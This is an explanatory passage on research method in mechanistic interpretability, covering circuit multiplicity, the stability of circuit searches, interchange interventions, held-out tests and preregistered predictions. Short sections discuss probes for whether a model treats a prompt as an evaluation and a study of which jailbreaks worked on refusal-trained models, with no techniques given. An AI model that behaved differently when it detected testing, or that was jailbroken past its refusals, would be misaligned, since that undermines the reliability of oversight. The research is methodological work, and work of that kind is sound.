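### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When they ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, 85 circuits made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average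 of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms fit perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto neurons in 159 different ways. The kind of intervention that settled the case of A OR B therefore does not always narrow the candidates to one.

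As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to at least 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. A perfect circuit can remain perfect when we add a component, as "A only" does when we add B, so many of the 85 circuits may just be other circuits with components added. But preferring small circuits did not single out one explanation in these experiments either.

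Nobody can search a large network exhaustively for circuits, but Méloux and colleagues found a lower bound on the number in a medium-sized one. They trained the network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

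Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that people who only want to predict or steer a model may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more when someone relies on a circuit being complete. If a developer disables pathway A to stop an unwanted behaviour, pathway B will still produce it.

### How much circuits change with the data and settings

Researchers usually publish the result of one circuit search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search many times on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The three tasks were naming the person who receives something, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year as in the prompt about the war. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

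| What changed between searches | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New sets of prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 20 edges with an overlap of 0.561 share about 14 edges. Resampling should change an average about as much as collecting new data does, so the gap between the first two rows probably comes from some other difference in the set-up. The third row is not fully comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb task.

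Changing the search settings had larger effects. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). Both had a circuit error of about 0.2, as we would expect if the model had several adequate circuits. For the task of naming the recipient, two circuits of six and nine edges shared a single edge, but both disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither explains enough of the model's behaviour for them to count as rival explanations.

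Part of the instability comes from variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact importance of an edge typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean, so this source alone is manageable. The common approximations were noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean. The search then keeps or drops each edge based on a cutoff, so a small difference between samples can change which edges are in the circuit.

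Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the mean overlap across at least 100 resamples, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also warn that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally good, since more data or better approximations might remove it. A circuit can also be stable without being the only one. In the A OR B network, a search that breaks ties alphabetically would return "A only" every time, with a perfect overlap of 1.

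### Testing published circuits

In 2024, before these studies, Shi and colleagues (a different team from the one that re-examined the Platonic hypothesis) had turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores the circuit.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
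- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits that a compiler wrote into small transformers, so the right answer was known. The other four came from earlier research.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
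| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (next argument in a Python function's documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Naming the recipient, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing the year, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit passes each test when the data show no fault, so a test with few prompts could pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a fault. The equivalence test would also fail a circuit that was very slightly worse on every prompt, because it counts how often the circuit scores lower, not by how much.

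Two easier tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones, built from random paths between the model's input and output. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the 5% level, that it is more faithful than 90% of such random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model, and the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 90% of it. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The published circuits were therefore much better than chance, though they fell short of the ideals.

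The removal test had a flaw, however. For the two GPT-2 circuits, patching every edge in the model did less damage than patching only the circuit's edges. This did not happen when the researchers replaced activations with zeros, so the result depends partly on how they removed the circuit. Both circuits were also just as faithful without some of their edges, about half for the year circuit and about a fifth for the recipient circuit.

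Redundancy can make it impossible to meet all three ideals together. In the A OR B network, "A only" fails to localise the behaviour, because B still produces it after A is removed. The circuit with both nodes is not minimal, because removing either one leaves the behaviour intact. The empty circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour. A failed test may therefore reflect how the network works rather than a mistake in finding the circuit.

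Later work moved beyond testing one circuit at a time. The exhaustive search showed that many circuits can be perfectly faithful at once, and the 2026 variance study tested the search itself. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying it. They alter the parts of each model outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged, and check whether the altered versions of one model resemble the other model as closely as they resemble the model they came from.

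For the recipient task, the score averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier reports that the two families use different circuits. But models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ. The method also needs a circuit to start from, so it does not avoid the problem of choosing one.

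### Interchange interventions and flexible maps

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, the next word after "Ann and Bob met. Bob gave the book to" should be "Ann". A possible algorithm first records whether the giver was the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

An interchange intervention tests whether the model stores that record. The researcher runs the prompt about Ann and Bob, but replaces the part of the activation thought to hold the record with its value from a prompt where the first person is the giver. If the model uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Bob". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models.

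The record may not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. A few of these coordinates should hold the record. The researchers swap those coordinates and then apply the map in reverse. Training adjusts the map to maximize accuracy.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. For the proof to hold, the inputs must also be countable, each layer must keep enough information to identify the input, every layer must have some activation that produces each output, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

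We can explain the result by treating the map as a lookup table. Every input produces a different activation, so each swapped activation corresponds to a particular pair of inputs. The map can then send each pair to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The accuracy is perfect because the map itself performs the algorithm's computation.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. For the recipient task, a flexible map reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the result goes further than the theorem, which assumes the network can. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability.

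An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. The random models then no longer fit the algorithm perfectly, so high accuracy is evidence about the trained model. But this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly. A linear map will miss any variable stored in another way. A study that assumes the hypothesis also can't use its results as independent evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues found the pattern of linear results suggestive but could not justify the restriction formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task.

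Testing the map on new material is another safeguard, and it does not assume linearity. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from training, as we would expect a lookup table to do. Researchers could also fit the same kind of map to random networks and publish both accuracies, which would show how much the map can achieve without a trained model.

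### Rival accounts of group multiplication

The dispute over networks trained on group multiplication shows that two accounts can each rest on a real and striking pattern. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements, x and y, and must name the single rearrangement equivalent to y followed by x. Mathematicians understand this task completely.

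In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that the network's weights matched entries of matrices from representation theory, a branch of algebra. Each rearrangement has a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices for x and y, then compares the product with each candidate answer z by multiplying it by the matrix that undoes z. For one family of these matrices, the diagonal entries of the result add up to the number of objects left in place minus one. This sum is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

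*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in the same task. Many neurons responded to sets of rearrangements, such as all 24 that move object 1 to place 3. Suppose y moves object 1 to place j, and x moves whatever is in place k to place 3. Doing y and then x moves object 1 to place 3 only if j = k. A neuron for this set has one input that depends on j and another that depends on k, and the inputs cancel when j = k. When they don't cancel, the neuron favours answers outside the set. Stander and colleagues warned that observational data can be consistent with more than one theory.

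Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in all the networks they examined. The matrix account did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. The set-based account did not specify which of many possible weights would make the inputs cancel, and some of those weights would also make the inputs cancel for wrong pairs.

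Wu and colleagues filled the gap with five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. Rearranging the objects permutes these vectors. In the example above, the neuron compares the vectors for j and k along one fixed direction. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of object and place. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they show both earlier patterns.

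Their account also explained why networks in the first study learned one family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 5² = 25 neurons for the common family and 10² = 100 for the rarer one.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues asked how much of a network's accuracy each could prove. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
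2. Calculate how far the right answer's score exceeds every other score in that version.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must get all of these right.

An incorrect explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the third step measures how far the explanation is from the real weights. Running all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it gives a good bound in less time.

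They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed nothing for about half the networks, many of which visibly departed from it, for example because they lacked neurons for some of the 25 combinations. The account based on sets guaranteed 0% for all 100.

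A bound of 0% does not refute an account, since the researchers may have been too pessimistic in turning an informal explanation into a calculation. A high bound is much stronger evidence for an account. Interventions were less informative here. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the set-based account could not be correct, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

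*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) later analysed why networks trained on group composition learn features from representation theory. This helps to explain why Chughtai and colleagues saw those features, but we can't use it to choose between accounts that both include them.

Proofs of this kind are much harder to produce for language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated guaranteed limits on how far an SAE's reconstruction can differ from the real activations when someone replaces words with synonyms. In GPT-2, these limits became looser in later layers. The largest errors they could provoke also grew, so the SAEs themselves were less faithful there. Their method checks one layer at a time and can't yet guarantee anything about the whole model's answers.

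## Tests on held-out words, datasets and models

Few findings about language models are proved, so researchers usually have to check them on new material. A held-out test uses words, inputs, datasets or models that the researcher did not use to find the pattern. It guards well against coincidences, but how much a success shows depends on what the researcher held out.

### Why the best result shrinks

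Suppose a researcher uses each of 1,000 directions to classify 100 film reviews as positive or negative, and none of the directions is better than chance. Each gets about 50 reviews right, with a standard deviation of 5. If the directions are independent, the best one will get about 66 right, a score that any one of them would reach less than once in 1,000 tries. On 100 new reviews, that direction will get 50 right on average and will almost always score between 40 and 60.

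A direction's score is its real accuracy plus luck, so picking the highest score favours directions that were lucky. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes selecting and testing on the same data as circular analysis, or double dipping. In one of its examples, researchers divide neurons by how active they were before a treatment. The quiet neurons then become more active, which can happen even if the treatment does nothing, because some were quiet only by chance.

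Selecting on a small sample can also discard a real effect. If one of the 1,000 directions had a true accuracy of 60%, it would score highest on the small sample only about one time in ten. If the selection used 1,000 reviews, the best useless direction would average about 55%, and the real one would nearly always score highest.

### How a split leaks

Splitting the data helps only if the researcher makes every choice on one side of the split. Suppose the researcher picks the best of the 1,000 useless directions on 200 reviews and only then splits the reviews in half. That direction will be right about 61% of the time on each half, so the second half will seem to confirm the first. A weaker version of this leak occurs when the researcher fits a probe on one half after choosing the layer, threshold or prompt template using all the data.

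Real searches can be nearly this large. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. They scored the probes on a single dataset and kept the best one from each training dataset. Those six scores are probably too high because each was selected as the best of 80, so evidence that the probes work has to come from the later validation.

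One solution is to choose the layer using only the training data, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Another is to choose it on a separate validation set and keep the final test data out of the choice, as *PRISM* (2026) does. *PRISM* warns that the winning layer's validation score is not independent confirmation.

Researchers can also measure how much choosing a layer using the test data inflates accuracy. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to read properties such as a word's last letter at 12 layers of each model. They used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the others. When they chose the layer without using the test part, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points lower per task than when they reported the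 layer with the best test accuracy. The difference was small partly because they had 800 examples per task and only 12 layers to choose from.

Related examples need to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Acharya and colleagues kept all examples of a word together, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps the two versions of each question together. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) suggests running cross-validation twice, once with related examples kept together and once with a random split. The gap between the two scores is an easy way to measure leakage.

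### What each level of holding out supports

| Held out | Claim that a success supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the same texts | The pattern holds throughout these texts | The texts' topics and wording |
| New words or prompts from the same source | The pattern extends to similar inputs | The source's format and habits |
| A whole dataset | The pattern survives a change of source | Features that all the datasets share |
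| Networks with other random seeds | This kind of training tends to produce the pattern | This architecture and training data |
| Another model family | Several designs produce the pattern | Similar training text, or the method of analysis |

The test of category vectors on 30% of each category's words, for example, belongs in the second row.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared some of these levels using probes that detect malicious prompts in 18 datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe) was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on test sets from the same sources, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time.

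Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But the gap was also large for datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Some of the gap may be due to new kinds of attack in the held-out datasets, which would reflect a limit of the probe rather than its use of a shortcut.

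*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows why findings need to be tested on several datasets. A neuron in BERT, or a linear combination of neurons, can seem to represent one simple concept when it really represents something far more complex. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this illusion partly to the narrow range of sentences in common text collections. A pattern found in one collection may therefore not hold in another.

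New inputs can also show that an apparent difference between mechanisms is false. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the circuit that copies a repeated sequence, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two mechanisms.

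### A symmetry that disappeared on a second dataset

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied Mamba, a type of language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. A gate controls how strongly each token changes the summary. It opens unusually wide at boundaries, such as newlines and the start-of-text marker. In Mamba-2, the newer version, each gate serves a group of channels called a head.

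Jiang and Zhang used wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to identify specialist heads whose gates responded to the start marker but not to other kinds of token. They planned a grid of 12,096 cells, covering every combination of 4 models, 6 interventions, 7 sets of heads or channels, 6 ranges of layers, 4 tasks and 3 random seeds. They postponed two of the tasks and evaluated the remaining 6,048 cells.

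In the largest Mamba-2 model, silencing the 254 specialist heads raised the loss on the first eight tokens by 1.70 nats more than silencing random heads did. A rise of one nat means that the model's probability for the correct token falls, on average, to about 37% of what it was. Jiang and Zhang then chose a second set of 254 heads by how strongly they activated. The two sets had only 13 heads in common, but silencing the second had an effect of 2.40 nats.

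Without the 13 shared heads, the remaining specialists still had an effect of 0.82 nats on the first eight tokens, but the rest of the second set had none. When the loss was measured on newlines instead, both groups of remaining heads had an effect. The specialists therefore matter, but they are not the only set of heads that does. Jiang and Zhang added this comparison while revising the paper, after the preregistered grid.

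They also repeated 102 cells on Pile-10k, which contains code, web text and books. The specialists' effect in the Mamba-2 models was at least about as large there. A second result disappeared. When they fixed the gates of newline specialists at their average value, the loss on newlines changed as follows:

| Dataset | Change in loss for the four models, in nats |
|---|---|
| wikitext-2 | +0.58, −0.05, −0.15, −0.58 |
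| Pile-10k | +0.003, −0.002, +0.03, +0.04 |

On wikitext-2, the effect fell steadily from one model to the next, ending at a similar size but with the opposite sign. Jiang and Zhang reclassified this symmetry and two other findings as specific to wikitext-2. They suggest that newlines play a regular role in Wikipedia articles but mean many different things in code, poetry and lists.

The size of the grid is another possible explanation. Not counting seeds, the evaluated cells contain 504 sets of four results, with one result per model in each set. If the order within each set were random, about 42 sets would rise at every step or fall at every step, and a few of those might also look symmetrical.

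Jiang and Zhang used the second dataset, Pile-10k, only to test whether the same heads and channels had the same effect. They did not repeat the search for newline specialists on it, so the specialists there might be other units.

### Predicting what a model will do with new inputs

Researchers can also try to predict a network's behaviour on held-out inputs from its internals. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string labelled "true" had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every "false" string failed both conditions. A network could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check nesting. Strings such as "))((" distinguish the two rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

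All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings but followed different rules on new ones. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, marked the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings.

They then compared three ways of predicting which networks would follow that rule. The scores are again AUROCs.

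| Predictor | Random split of networks | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the networks were split at random into training and test sets, internal measures seemed to be worse predictors than the number of layers and other training settings. When the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that was absent from the training set, the internal measures still worked but the settings were almost useless. Someone interested in new kinds of network would therefore have chosen the wrong predictor from the random split alone. The second comparison covers only six combinations of settings, and Li and colleagues defined the heads while studying this same population of networks, so a new population would provide a cleaner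 test.

Predicting the rule also did not show that the heads carried it out. Most networks with these heads had a type whose removal made them follow the nesting rule more often on new strings, and only the rarer type supported the rule. In a second task, turning English statements into questions, a different head predicted which rule 79 networks would follow, but removing it had almost no effect. A head can therefore help predict which rule a network will follow without being the right component to edit.

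### Which findings should carry over between models

*Position* (2026), which calls for more study of training, notes that most circuit analyses cover one model and often only one checkpoint. But in the bracket experiment, changing only the random seed for the starting weights or the data order sometimes changed a network's accuracy on new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 seeds of its search method. The method is stable by design because it leaves out components whose inclusion is uncertain. Since the seeds varied only the search, the overlap does not show whether a retrained network would have the same circuit.

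Before asking whether a circuit carries over, we need to decide what would count as the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five kinds of correspondence:

- **Function:** the components do the same job.
- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth.
- **Development:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
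- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards shared function as the minimum requirement. He expects a mechanism to carry over if it works directly on tokens, the model's own units, and clearly helps predict the next token. His main example is induction heads. He considers mechanisms defined by abstract human concepts less promising. He also favours simple operations that could help explain more abstract behaviour.

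Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, but their layer varied. Claims about when the heads form therefore generalize better across these models than claims about which layer they form in. The models all belong to one family trained on the same data, and Trott measured what the heads attend to, not what they contribute to the output.

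Larger models also had stronger previous-token heads. Trott used the strongest head in each model, and larger models have more heads to choose from, so selection may explain part of that trend.

### When held-out data share the same fault

Held-out data from the same source usually have the same artefacts. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) gives an extreme example from a benchmark for diagnosing pneumonia in children. A classifier that used only properties of the files reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in cross-validation on the training data, but only 0.496 on the official test set, which is no better than guessing.

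Using several datasets doesn't help if they all have the same flaw. Probes for evaluation awareness are meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as real use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, notes that test prompts usually look like benchmark questions, while real prompts look like conversation. She trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. When she rewrote real users' prompts in benchmark format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests.

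When Devbunova trained a new probe on both kinds of prompt, each in both formats, the error fell to 7.2%. But the prompts used to measure this error came from the same sources as the training prompts, and all the real-use prompts came from one collection, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection. The probe also labelled all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as real use, which suggests it had not learned a general concept of being tested.

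A pattern created by the method of analysis, such as the parabola that appears when PCA is applied to a random walk, will pass every held-out test. Repeating the analysis on ten model families would only make the finding look more secure. Researchers also need to run the null model on the held-out material and check that the pattern appears in the real system but not in the null model.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A useless direction has a 4.4% chance of classifying at least 59 of 100 new reviews correctly. If a researcher tests 20 independent such directions on the same 100 reviews, the chance that at least one does this well is about 60%. New model families are harder to find than new reviews. Researchers have developed many of their methods on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma, so these models are no longer fully independent tests of those methods.

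## Predictions registered before the analysis

Repeated use weakens a test set, so researchers should decide what to look for before they open it. In preregistration, they file a dated record of their predictions, measures and success thresholds before seeing the data, so that other people can check what they decided and when.

### What a registration has to fix

A registration is usable if a second person could run the analysis from it and reach the same conclusion without asking the author. It should state the hypothesis, the exact model and layer, the inputs, the test statistic, the null model, the threshold for passing, the rules for excluding data, and the results that would count as failure.

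Vague wording in a prediction leaves choices to be made later. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied how a small language model learns a grammatical rule early in training and then loses it. One of their predictions was that certain abilities would stay "within noise" after they edited the training text. To score it, they first had to choose a threshold, which they set at within 0.05 of the original accuracy. They made this choice before computing the verdict and logged it, but they would not have needed to make it if they had registered a number with the prediction.

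A single pass mark can't separate a missing effect from a test too weak to find one. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, handled this well in a study of whether models compute and use intermediate values in arithmetic. The main test is an interchange intervention: it swaps in the part of an activation thought to hold the value from another problem, and checks whether the answer changes to match. The rules allow four verdicts:

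- **Used:** the swap works in at least 10 percentage points more cases than swapping a random part, and the confidence interval lies above zero.
- **Not used:** the upper end of the interval is below 2 points.
- **Unclear:** the result falls between those marks.
- **Unscorable:** a check that should have worked, such as swapping the whole activation, did not.

A pass mark is also worthless if the result can't miss it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four marks for an explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. The explanation was a cleaned-up copy of the network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. Two more marks compared the predicted and measured effects of removing components, but the prediction method was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. Only the fourth mark, which compared the network's outputs with the correct answers,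 could be missed, and it was, with 1.74 times the permitted error. McCann discloses all this. The marks became real tests when McCann applied the explanation to networks trained from other random seeds, where the predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, below the required 0.99.

The registration should also fix the amount of data, since stopping when the result looks good raises the false positive rate. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) argues that a small pilot can predict how much testing a claim about a mechanism will need, so researchers can register that amount along with the claim, as in clinical trials. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) instead proposes a way to test circuits and other causal claims that remains valid however often the researcher checks the result during testing.

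### A registration for the circle of months

Here is a short registration for one claim about a language model that nobody has yet examined for it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The twelve months lie in calendar order around a closed loop. |
| Model and layer | One named checkpoint with 32 layers; the output of layer 16 at the last token of the month's name |
| Inputs | 50 listed sentence openings, each followed by every month. Average the 50 activations for each month. |
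| Test statistic | Plot the twelve averages on their first two principal components and sort them by angle around their centre. Count how many of the 12 pairs of calendar neighbours, including December and January, are neighbours on the loop. |
| Null | Every order of the twelve points is equally likely. |
| Pass mark | At least 10 of the 12 pairs, and a distance from December to January of at most twice the median distance between the other calendar neighbours |
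| Exclusions | Drop an opening only if it produces a numerical error. Drop no months. |
| No verdict | More than five openings drop out, or the same code does not find the loop in Mistral 7B, where earlier work found one. |
| Failure | Any other result. Other layers count as exploratory. |
| Limit of a pass | A pass does not show that the model uses the loop for calendar arithmetic. |

The words before "March" and "May" have to make clear that these are months, because the model has not yet processed anything after the name.

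Only 55 of the roughly 20 million possible orders keep at least 10 of the 12 pairs of consecutive months together. These are the calendar order itself and 54 others in which one stretch of the year runs backwards, such as a swap of June and July. A random order therefore has about a 1 in 363,000 chance of keeping at least 10 pairs together.

The distance rule is meant to exclude the parabola that PCA produces from a random walk. Twelve points along that parabola are also in perfect order when sorted by angle, so it would pass as a loop on the count alone. But its two ends are about seven times as far apart as typical neighbours, so it fails the distance rule.

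Most models trained on ordinary text should still pass this test, given what word statistics produce, so a failure would be more informative than a pass. If the claim were that the model calculates with the loop, the registration would need to specify an intervention, with loops in the wrong order as the null.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, builds registration into a three-stage procedure, the Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline:

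1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register the test, and only then generate the data from networks that played no part in finding the mechanism.
2. **Intervene.** Change the weights or activations that the mechanism depends on, with controls, and measure how the effect grows with the size of the change.
3. **Validate.** Test the claim under new conditions without readjusting any settings.

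Bugaud tried the pipeline on Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The mechanism concerned hidden-state dimensions that do not vary with the input. On 300 fresh networks, the blind prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and the test caught 92.0% of the true cases. Altering the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts. The claim held in all 160 cases of the transfer test, which ran at 12.5 times the original scale with all settings frozen.

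Bugaud gives the transfer result a p-value below 10⁻⁷¹, but a run of 160 successes is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%, even if the cases are independent. The number of rejected hypotheses is more unusual, since 13 of the 15 candidates failed their registered thresholds. If the paper had presented only the two that passed, readers would have had little way to tell that the others had been tested.

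The evidence comes from small recurrent networks, which take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds of them. Nobody can train 300 new copies of a frontier language model, so a claim about one particular model has to be tested on new inputs.

### What happened to registered predictions in 2026

Several studies of language models published this year report all or nearly all of their registered predictions. Besides the work by Li and Sreedhar and by Shalev Merin, two studies are useful examples. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examines where a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign during a calculation, and whether changing the activations there changes the sign. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round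 refusals) worked on each of 150 small models trained for the study to refuse harmful requests.

| Study | Predictions | Passed | Failed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 30 | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| Chang and colleagues, results in the main text only | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0 |

The pass rates are not comparable, because a cautious researcher can register predictions that are almost certain to come true. Some of Chang and colleagues' 14 passes rest on a point estimate with a wide interval. Their second table, which covers results reported only in the appendices, omits most of the checks that passed, so it can't be used to calculate an overall rate.

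**Failed predictions became main findings.** Li and Sreedhar's model learned early in training to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", reaching 94% accuracy, but its accuracy later fell to almost zero. They predicted that adding enough supporting sentences to the training text would bring the rule back, but it did not return in any of three runs, however many sentences they added. Removing the supporting sentences destroyed the rule, as predicted. This asymmetry is now in the paper's title. Chang and colleagues predicted that the choice of pretraining data would affect which jailbreaks work at least as much as the random seed would. Instead, a new pretraining seed lowered the correlation between models by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only a further 0.032. Without the registrations, readers could easily have assumed that both teams had expected these results.

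When a prediction received no verdict, it was often because a check had found a problem with the measurement. In one of Li and Sreedhar's experiments, an edit to the training text also damaged unrelated abilities in two of three runs. They recorded no verdict, although the prediction would have passed if they had ignored the damage. After both predictions from their theory of which rules survive had failed, they discovered an error their checks had not caught: their counter had missed every girl's name in the web text because the tokenizer split the names into pieces. Running the counter on a sample of that text before registration would have revealed the error.

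The scoring was sometimes uneven. Agarwal and colleagues made six predictions for each of five models, and labelled five of the six failures "near-misses". For Mistral, the prediction about where the sign appears passed on one task and narrowly missed on the other, and they counted it as a near-miss. They counted the same pattern as confirmed for Phi-4, because that model's registration had a rule for pooling the tasks. One of the 23 confirmed predictions was exploratory, because the team added the experiment later. Without it, 22 of 28 predictions were confirmed.

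The most persuasive of their correct predictions was that an intervention would have little effect. They registered that it would change at most 10% of Phi-4's signs, even though they could locate the decision sharply in that model. It changed 6 of 145 (4%). In Mistral, the same kind of intervention changed 46 of 80 (58%).

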